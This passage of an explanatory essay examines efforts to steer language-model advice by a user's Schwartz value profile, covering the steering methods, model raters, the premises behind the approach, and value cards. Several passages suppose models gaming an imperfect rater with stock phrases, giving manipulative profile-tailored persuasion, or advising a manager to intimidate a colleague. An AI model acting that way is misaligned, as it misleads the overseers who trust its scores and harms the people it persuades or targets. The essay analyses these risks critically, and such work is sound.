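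A model can also roughly match a group's spread of answers while predicting each person's answers poorly. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 14 models that return a probability for each point on an answer scale. The models received eleven facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, such as age, position and sector, and predicted their answers to 68 items about work. Averaged over the 100 people, the probabilities came fairly close to how often people chose each answer. But all 14 models predicted individuals' answers worse than the answer frequencies of other respondents did. A statistical model trained on other employees improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%, so the eleven facts contained little information about how a particular person would answer.

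### Small changes to the test

The results also depend on how researchers format the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or having the model reply with a number instead of the full answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the study's figure for how much 15 countries differ from one another. In the later study, naming a country produced an improvement of at most 0.075. The two studies measured change differently, but the format effect could easily hide an improvement that small.

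Khan and colleagues also found that when they grouped models and countries by a few cultural dimensions, the groupings were close to random and changed depending on which dimensions they included. So a model that answers like people in Japan on some questions may not do so on others. Even prompts that they had optimized to make a model answer like people from a given country produced erratic answers.

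They also re-examined a study by Mazeika and colleagues that inferred models' preferences from forced choices, such as whether to save ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The main findings did not hold up when models could answer that they were indifferent. Rokeach's rankings have the same weakness because they do not allow ties.

Some results are more stable. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompts and other orders of the options, and their conclusions stayed the same. An average over 1,498 questions can be stable even if many single answers change. But *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) shows that this stability should not be taken for granted. It tested four small models on 143 questions from the World Values Survey. One of them, Mistral, wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and how closely its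 answers matched American averages depended on how the software chose each next word. When the software drew the word at random from the likely ones, the mean squared difference was 0.022, about as small as the difference between two Western countries. When it always took the most likely word, the difference was 0.188, while the largest difference between any two countries in the comparison, Germany and Iran, was 0.069.

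Libovický also checked which answers go together. For example, people who want religion to play a stronger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model can match people's average answer to both questions and still combine the answers in ways people rarely do. Libovický measured how much these correlation patterns differ. Human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart from each other, while the models were 1.1 to 2.1 away from people. Mistral's closest match on the averages was 1.62 away on this measure, because its answers were much more strongly correlated than people's are.

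### Steering by one person's profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoid some of these problems by having people fill in the questionnaire and the model give advice. Their profiles come from 959 Americans who completed the 57-item PVQ. They selected 152 of these profiles, eight for each value that can rank first, to be as different from one another as possible. The average results therefore describe a deliberately varied set of users, not a typical sample.

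The advice concerns 1,501 invented situations in which two values conflict. Language models wrote them for 132 pairs of values, and other models removed those in which the conflict was unclear or one side was much easier to defend. In one situation, someone has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but also organizes medicine deliveries for three older neighbours and gives a sister's newborn twins their late-evening bottles. Conflicts like these come up in real conversations with chatbots, though rarely in the first message. Of 10,000 sampled opening requests, 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved such a conflict.

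For each situation, a language model rates the relevance of each of the 19 values as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this relevance score, r, by the user's centred score for the value, u. Suppose Nina asks whether to take over her grandfather's boatyard and be her own boss. Her question is clearly about independence and tradition, and partly about money.

| | u | r | u × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | +0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
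| Tradition | +0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Wealth | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The two values with the highest products steer the reply, in this case independence and tradition. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped at two because adding more values tended to weaken the effect of each and make the text less coherent.

They then steer the model in three ways, which they also combine:

- *Prompting* tells the model which two values to favour, and names up to two relevant values with negative scores that it should treat as less important.
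- *Activation steering* adds numbers to the model's internal state as it writes, which push the text towards a value.
- *Fine-tuning* trains a small set of extra weights for each value on pairs of replies, so that the model comes to prefer the reply that expresses the value.

The prompt leaves out some information about Nina. It states that she "STRONGLY values" both independence and tradition, although +0.4 is barely above her own average. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave the model a user's full profile for comparison, they labelled a score of +0.4 "near average". With errors as large as those in the Cardiff sample, Nina's score for tradition could fall below zero on another day, and then it would not affect the reply. The prompt also lists wealth as a lower priority for her, although a negative centred score does not mean that she is indifferent to money.

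### How closely the replies fit

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rates how strongly a reply expresses each value from 1 to 6. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then score the reply by calculating the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's scores, using only the values relevant to the situation. If the rater gives Nina's reply 5 for independence, 4 for tradition and 2 for wealth, the order matches her profile and the correlation is 1. If tradition gets 2 and wealth gets 4 instead, the correlation is 0.5.

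The main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on situations held back from training. A second model rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply's reasoning supported its advice.

| Method | Rank correlation with the profile | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.131 | 4.0 |
| Demographic data | 0.133 | 4.0 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.6 |
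| Two selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.8 |
| Activation steering and selected values | 0.478 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning and selected values | 0.522 | 3.4 |

Information about a user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics made practically no difference. The prompt with selected values did better than the full profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to choosing the relevant values and contrasting them with less important ones. The contrast seems to account for much of the improvement. In a smaller test, removing the values to play down lowered the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, almost the same as the full profile's correlation in the main test.

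The best method scored 0.522, about what Nina's reply would score with tradition and wealth in the wrong order. The same method reached 0.593 on Qwen3-8B, another small model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight commercial model that the researchers could steer only by prompting, the selected values raised the correlation from 0.064 to 0.354. None of these was a leading model, so a stronger one might follow a profile more closely.

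Self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, were the hardest for models to express. With the best method, the average correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on the user's top value, and was lowest for people who put power over others first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that developers have trained models to be caring and cautious, so advice that favours status or control conflicts with that training. In the residency example, the user cared most about achievement, independence and wealth. The model recommended staying at home when it had no user information or only demographic data, and taking the residency when it had the user's values.

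### Who judges whether a reply fits

Poole and Jahanbakhsh define alignment as a reply's consistency with the user's profile, as rated by a model. They did not ask the 152 people whether the advice suited them, because users who judge whether a reply reflects their values may also respond to other qualities that change with personalization. A user might prefer a reply because it is clearer or more confident, and take that as a sign that it reflects their values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that even trained readers agree only moderately about which values a text expresses, and they cite earlier work in which language models agreed with the consensus of human readers better than individual readers did.

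One study checked the model's ratings against those of 51 people, who read replies written with and without the two selected values in the prompt and rated how strongly each reply emphasized certain values. For the targeted values, the participants' average rating rose by 0.19 points on the six-point scale, from 4.44 to 4.62 (the published averages are rounded). Ratings of other values hardly changed. The prompt therefore had the intended effect on human readers, but the effect was small. The participants' ratings correlated 0.48 with the model's.

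Poole and Jahanbakhsh showed participants only replies produced by prompting. They left out fine-tuned replies because differences in style might have influenced the readers, so the figure of 0.522 depends entirely on the model's ratings. The rater is a GPT model, and GPT models also wrote and labelled the pairs of replies used for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model may partly have learned what GPT models label as expressing a value, which may not match what people see in the text. The rater could also be as sensitive to format as the models that Khan and colleagues tested. Reversing its scale or rewording its instructions would be a simple check, although an error that affected every method equally would not change which of them did best.

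Even a perfect rater could show only that a reply expresses the values in the profile in the right order, not that the user would recognize it as reflecting what matters to them or that the advice is any good. Hanna and Emre have identical profiles, so any reply scores the same for both. A reply that urged them to honour tradition by playing at the Saturday festival could get full marks for Hanna, even though she keeps the Sabbath.

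The study of human readers came close to testing this. The participants had filled in the PVQ themselves, and the system had selected the targeted values from their profiles. But they were asked to ignore how important a value was to them and whether they agreed with the advice. Researchers could instead show each person two replies to the same question, one steered by their own profile and one by a stranger's, and ask which fits them better. Because the same method would produce both replies, differences in clarity or style should matter less. If people chose the stranger's version about as often as their own, a high rank correlation would be little evidence that the replies reflected their values.

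## Should a language model be aligned to a person's answer profile?

Even if people usually preferred the reply steered by their own profile, that would not settle whether developers should build assistants this way. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The profile measures this person's values well enough.
2. A person's values should shape how an assistant answers them.
3. Matching the priorities in the profile respects those values.
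4. The match still holds once a system optimizes for it.

The argument fails if any one of them is false.

### Is the profile good enough?

The accuracy a profile needs depends on what its owner asks the model. If Marta wants ideas for a weekend walk, an error of one point in her nature score does little harm. If she asks whether to leave her job, a similar error in her security score could affect her for years.

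A system can also misapply an accurate profile when it decides which values a question raises. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use the same classifier for every user, and they acknowledge that one situation may raise different values for different people. Suppose Hanna, who keeps the Sabbath, asks about a job with Saturday shifts. For her, the question is largely about tradition, but a classifier given only the question would probably pick out money and independence. Her score for tradition would then have no effect on the reply.

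Many researchers don't address these problems because they don't explain what they mean by values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 frequently cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated values as measurable. In 82%, researchers used preferences in place of values, for instance by asking raters to choose the better of two replies. In 91%, they did not specify whose values they meant.

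These percentages are rough. The sample consists of papers that cite at least one of four well-known works, most of them about training models on human preferences, so a high figure for preferences was likely from the start. Pairs of readers also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

Research on profiles does better than most of this literature because it uses Schwartz's definition and states whose values it measures. But Smart and colleagues object to Schwartz too. They call his theory "ultimately monistic", meaning that it reduces value to a single dimension, because it resolves every conflict by ranking values by importance. This seems unfair to a theory with 19 separate goals. The objection applies better to the steering formula, which puts every value on one scale. Hanna cannot tell a system steered this way that she refuses to rank tradition against independence.

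### From what people value to what an assistant should do

The philosopher Iason Gabriel discussed the second premise in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). As Li summarizes him, a system can be aligned with different targets, such as people's instructions, preferences, interests or values. Suppose Marta asks for the cheapest flight to visit her father. Following her instruction means listing flights. But she might prefer an expensive direct flight, it might be in her interest to stay at home and rest, and her concern for nature is a reason to take the train. At best, the assistant can learn only about her concern for nature from her profile.

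Gabriel also uses the word "values" differently from Schwartz. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) quotes his definition of values as facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted. Marta's profile contains no such facts, so "Marta values nature" doesn't imply "the assistant should recommend the train". That conclusion also requires a principle about how an assistant ought to treat what people value.

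Gabriel doubts that one moral theory could supply this principle, because people disagree too much about morality. He looks for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. One candidate is that an assistant should help people pursue what they care about unless this wrongs someone else. That would allow it to use Marta's profile within a limit, which matters because serving one user faithfully can harm others. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of a political campaign under pressure from its rivals. Its model does exactly what it was told and produces messages so persuasive that voters can no longer trust what they read.

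Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are an unsuitable target for a general-purpose assistant because they change and depend on context. They propose that such an assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, and that a system with a narrower job should follow the standards of that job. In their view, the people affected should negotiate these standards.

This proposal handles some questions better than profile matching does. Suppose Marta asks whether the trees her airline plants cancel out the damage from her flights. The question is about nature, so a classifier would mark that value as relevant and the system would steer the reply towards it. But Marta and Jonas should get the same answer, whatever their scores. Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't steer the reply when a question raises no values, but that exception wouldn't cover factual questions like this one.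 If Marta asks where to go on holiday, however, a good adviser would want to know that she loves forests.

The two approaches also differ over users who put power first. Replies matched these users' profiles worst, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh treat as an inequality in whom the system can serve. That criticism is fair when an ambitious person asks about a promotion and the model keeps recommending modesty. But if a manager who puts power first asks how to respond to a junior colleague's complaint, advice to intimidate the colleague might match the manager's profile very well, though a good adviser wouldn't give it. The match score can't distinguish advice that is too timid from advice that rightly departs from the profile.

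The problem with role standards is that someone has to set them. Everyone affected by chatbots has never negotiated such standards together, so in practice companies decide what a good assistant does. A standard such as "take the client's priorities into account" also requires information about the client. Role standards and profiles can therefore work together. The role can determine when and how much a person's values should count, and a profile can partly describe those values. On this reading, the second premise is true of many requests for advice, but false of factual questions and of advice on how to treat other people badly.

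### Echoing priorities or reconsidering them

Marta suspects she is too cautious, but when she asks about the new job, a reply that follows her scores will favour the safe choice. Whether this respects her values depends on whether respect means accepting her priorities or helping her judge them.

An assistant has good reason to accept a person's priorities. It is her life, and she may have thought about it for longer than any conversation will last. An assistant that challenged everyone's priorities would in effect promote its developers' idea of a good life. Most people who ask where to eat or how to word an invitation don't want to examine their values first.

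The case for helping Marta reconsider is strongest when she isn't sure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak. This could create a loop in which the assistant recommends the safe job, Marta takes it and comes to value safety more, her next questionnaire reflects the change, and the assistant's advice becomes more cautious. A developer who checked only whether replies matched her current profile would miss this, because every reply would match. Kanwal and Tran's evidence comes from other kinds of choices, so it doesn't show that profile-based advice has this effect.

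They propose judging a system by how it changes people's preferences over time, including whether people would endorse the changes on reflection and whether the system manipulated them. These are better questions than whether a reply fits last month's scores, but they are much harder to answer. For example, Marta may sincerely endorse her new caution because the advice made her more cautious.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's steering prompt can make reconsidering harder, because playing down the values on which Marta scored low could remove the considerations she most needs to hear. A reply can also score lower for being balanced. Nina's reply matched her profile perfectly, with ratings of 5 for independence, 4 for tradition and 2 for wealth. If it gave the boatyard's finances as much attention as tradition, the rank correlation would drop from 1 to 0.87. Yet Nina may need to hear about the boatyard's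 debts because she doesn't think much about money.

An assistant could use Marta's profile to decide what to discuss first and still give the best case for the other side. Her scores would not show whether she wants advice that fits her priorities or a second opinion on them, but the assistant could ask her.

Matching advice to a user's values makes it welcome, but may also make it persuasive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that someone who wants to influence a user rather than help her could use her profile to tailor messages to her. For example, Marta's airline might describe flying as a way to see threatened forests before they disappear. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not measure how much more persuasive such messages would be, but they think any system that can personalize in this way carries the risk, so no change to the method would remove it. They recommend telling users when a text has been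 tailored to their values. They also think responsible use requires consent that users can withdraw, even when a system infers the profile from behaviour.

Disclosure would help Marta only a little if she never saw the untailored version. An assistant could let her compare the two, which an advertiser would have no reason to do.

### When the best match is partly luck

The fourth premise is about optimization. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 replies to Marta's question, scores each for how well it matches her profile, and sends her the one with the highest score. The score is sometimes too high, for example because the model that rates the replies responds to a turn of phrase, and sometimes too low. The chosen reply probably fits her well, but its score is probably also too high. This selection on error happens whenever someone picks the best of many options by an imperfect measure.

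We can work out the size of the effect in a simple case. Let

match score = true fit + error

where true fit and error are independent, follow bell-shaped curves around 0, and each have a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the match score is then √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell-shaped curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, so the winning reply scores about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Since fit and error vary equally, each contributes half of this on average. The true fit of the winner is therefore only about 1.8, while the reply that really fits best has a true fit of about 2.5.

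| Replies drafted | Winner's match score | Winner's true fit | Best true fit available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Choosing by the score still helps in this example, because a reply picked at random would have an average fit of 0. But the more replies the system tries, the more the chosen reply's score overstates its fit. The score is about 1.1 too high with 10 replies and about 2.3 too high with 1,000. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the assistant was improving twice as fast as it was.

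With a less accurate score, the best-scoring reply would fit the person less well. Scores in the example correlate 0.71 with true fit, but the model's ratings of expressed values correlated only 0.48 with those of human readers. If match scores also correlated 0.48 with true fit, the best-scoring of 100 replies would have a true fit of about 0.48 × 2.5 = 1.2. This is only an illustration, because the readers judged which values a reply emphasized, not how well it suited anyone.

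Real errors may also be more harmful than random ones. If the rater gives high marks to any reply that mentions "honouring your family's traditions", a system trained on its scores can learn to use such phrases everywhere. The score might then keep rising while true fit levelled off or fell. This is less likely in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study because they did not train directly on the ratings they used for the final test. However, related models produced the training data and the ratings.

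Optimizing for the match can also weaken the reasoning in replies. In a separate study, 52 people rated how well the reasoning in some of the replies supported the advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings averaged 4.10 for replies without personalization, 4.04 for those prompted with selected values and 3.88 for those that also used fine-tuning. Scores from the model that graded reasoning in the main test fell further, from 3.97 to 3.41. The human ratings suggest that the loss was real but small.

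Errors in the profile itself are a different problem, because they are the same for all 100 drafts. If Marta's score for tradition is too high, drafting more replies only produces a reply that fits the wrong score more closely. The system also makes this problem worse by steering by the relevant values with the highest scores, since a high score is more likely than a low one to contain an upward error. If someone scores 1 point above a group's average on a scale with a reliability of 0.59, like humility in the Cardiff sample, the best estimate of her error-free score is only about 0.6 above that average. The 152 test profiles probably contained more such errors than most, since the researchers picked them for being unusually different from one another.

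The fourth premise is therefore false as a general claim, though mild optimization may do little damage. Developers can limit the damage by drafting fewer replies, shrinking extreme scores towards the average before using them, and checking the selected replies with a rater that wasn't used to select them. A panel of users would be the most informative check.

### In defence of the questionnaire

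A defender of profiles can accept much of this and still argue that nineteen imperfect scores might serve Marta better than demographic data or no information at all. Without information about the user, a model still gives advice that favours some values over others, as it did in the residency example. Demographic data barely helped, and a system that relies on them treats people as typical members of their groups.

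A questionnaire is also unusually transparent. Marta knows the questions are about her values, can decline to answer, and can read the result in a few minutes. If her score for stimulation looks wrong, she can point to it. She could not do this with a model trained in the usual way, on people's choices between replies. Klingefjord and colleagues note that a small group of paid workers usually makes those choices, and that it is hard to see which values a given choice expresses or how it affected the model.

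This is a good argument for asking people about their values instead of guessing, but a weaker one for maximizing the match. Openness helps because Marta can object, and a system can follow her scores closely without ever giving her the chance. The argument also assumes that the profile stays with the assistant she gave it to.

Given the four premises, a profile could reasonably serve as a starting point for advice on personal questions, but the evidence doesn't support making the assistant match it as closely as possible.

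### Value cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues of the Meaning Alignment Institute tried to collect more specific information than scores. Following Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. If you choose a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you check that it is open and that the two of you can talk privately, but only the second criterion reflects what you value.

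In their study, a chatbot asked each person what they pay attention to when making a certain kind of choice. It then listed these things on a short, titled "value card" that the person could edit. People who value honesty can end up with different cards, because one attends to how strong the evidence is for what she says and another to whether her words feel true to who she is. Hanna's card might mention whether her brother would be frightened if he woke up alone, which a PVQ score can't convey.

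The researchers then combined the cards in a "moral graph", which records which values people consider wiser than others in a given context. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers added an arrow from the first value to the second. They then used a ranking method first developed for web pages to pick out the values with the most arrows leading to them, directly or indirectly.

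They tried this with 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. The process took about 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. About 97% of participants arrived at a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's place on the graph was fair, even if others had judged a different value wiser.

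On the first premise, cards record what a value means to someone better than scores do, but the evidence that they are accurate is mostly that participants said so. A language model wrote the cards, and people can accept fluent wording they would not have chosen, much as the visitors to the Swedish park accepted reversed answers. When participants picked cards that would be wise to use for their question, they chose cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). The researchers take this as a sign that the cards apply to new situations, but it could also mean that many cards are so agreeable that they suit almost any situation.

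The graph comes closer than a profile to answering Gabriel's question, because participants said what a chatbot should consider and not just what matters in their own lives. But it is meant to guide one model for many people, so where Marta's priorities differ from the values others consider wisest, it won't make the assistant follow hers.

It also allows for people reconsidering their values, since its arrows are supposed to represent learning. "Informed autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion mentioned most often, rose in the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. However, this is one value on one question, and the stories may have influenced the votes. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants.

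Each value on the graph applies only in certain contexts, which should keep a model from over-optimizing it everywhere. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a model could still over-optimize a value within a context. Their paper reports no results from a model trained on the graph, so, as with profiles, it is uncertain whether the match would hold after training.

### Richer models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), whose core contributors include all three inventors of the moral graph, treat the graph as one example of what they call thick models of value. They object that a list of preferences treats an addiction and a considered commitment alike. A written principle such as "be helpful", on the other hand, can mean almost anything. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the principle doesn't settle whether the assistant should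 provide them, refuse, or explain the ideas and let the student work out the answers.

A thick model limits what can count as a value without choosing people's values for them. It might include only criteria that someone sees as part of living well, or only those that grew out of real moral situations. It might also record why one value improves on another. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may come to see both as parts of respect for the other person, which helps her decide when each should come first.

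This could help with the first premise, because a model that accounted for what a value was for might distinguish Anton's craving from something he values. But the filter can also exclude too much. Edelman and colleagues say such a model might reject the criterion "acquiring wealth" as merely a means to other things, whereas the PVQ scores wealth separately. If Ines values wealth for its own sake, the model would exclude something she values. Philosophers who disagree about what valuing is would also choose different filters.

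The proposal is more ambitious than profile matching on the second premise. Edelman and colleagues argue that aligning single systems with their users isn't enough if companies and markets push those systems toward other goals. A platform may start from a user's wish for meaningful connection, measure it as daily visits, and end up encouraging her to scroll. A perfect profile of Marta would not prevent this if the company earned more by keeping her online. On the third premise, a record of Marta's reasons would give an assistant some basis for distinguishing a change of mind she would endorse from one that someone had manipulated her into.

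No one knows whether a richer model would withstand optimization. Its structure might make distortions easier to notice, but a system could learn to imitate good reasons just as it could learn to use phrases about tradition. In their own comparison, Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Letting users revise their profiles

A more modest option would keep the questionnaire but let Marta change how the assistant uses it. She could correct a score, add a note that she wants novelty in music but not at work, or exclude the profile from questions about her health. The assistant could list the values it favoured and played down beside each piece of advice, and let her see the reply without them. Researchers could build most of this with existing methods, since Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system already selects the values for each question.

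This would help most with the first premise, because Marta can supply the particular meanings and attachments that her scores leave out, and remove obvious mistakes. Her corrections would have limits, because she may not know what moves her, and she might trust an official-looking score more than her own doubts. The assistant could reduce the second risk by asking her what she thinks matters in a decision before showing her any numbers.

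On the second premise, revision lets Marta decide when her values should count, but not what she may ask an assistant to do to other people, so role standards would still have to apply. On the third, if she saw that a reply had played down excitement, she might ask for the other side. That would also give her some protection against value capture, as long as the assistant kept asking and did not treat her settings as final.

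Revision would give developers evidence that the match score doesn't provide, although it would not stop the system from selecting on error. If Marta and others like her keep rejecting replies that scored highly, something is wrong with the score, the profiles or the way the system uses them. Their rejections would also be imperfect evidence, because people sometimes reject good advice they don't want to hear.
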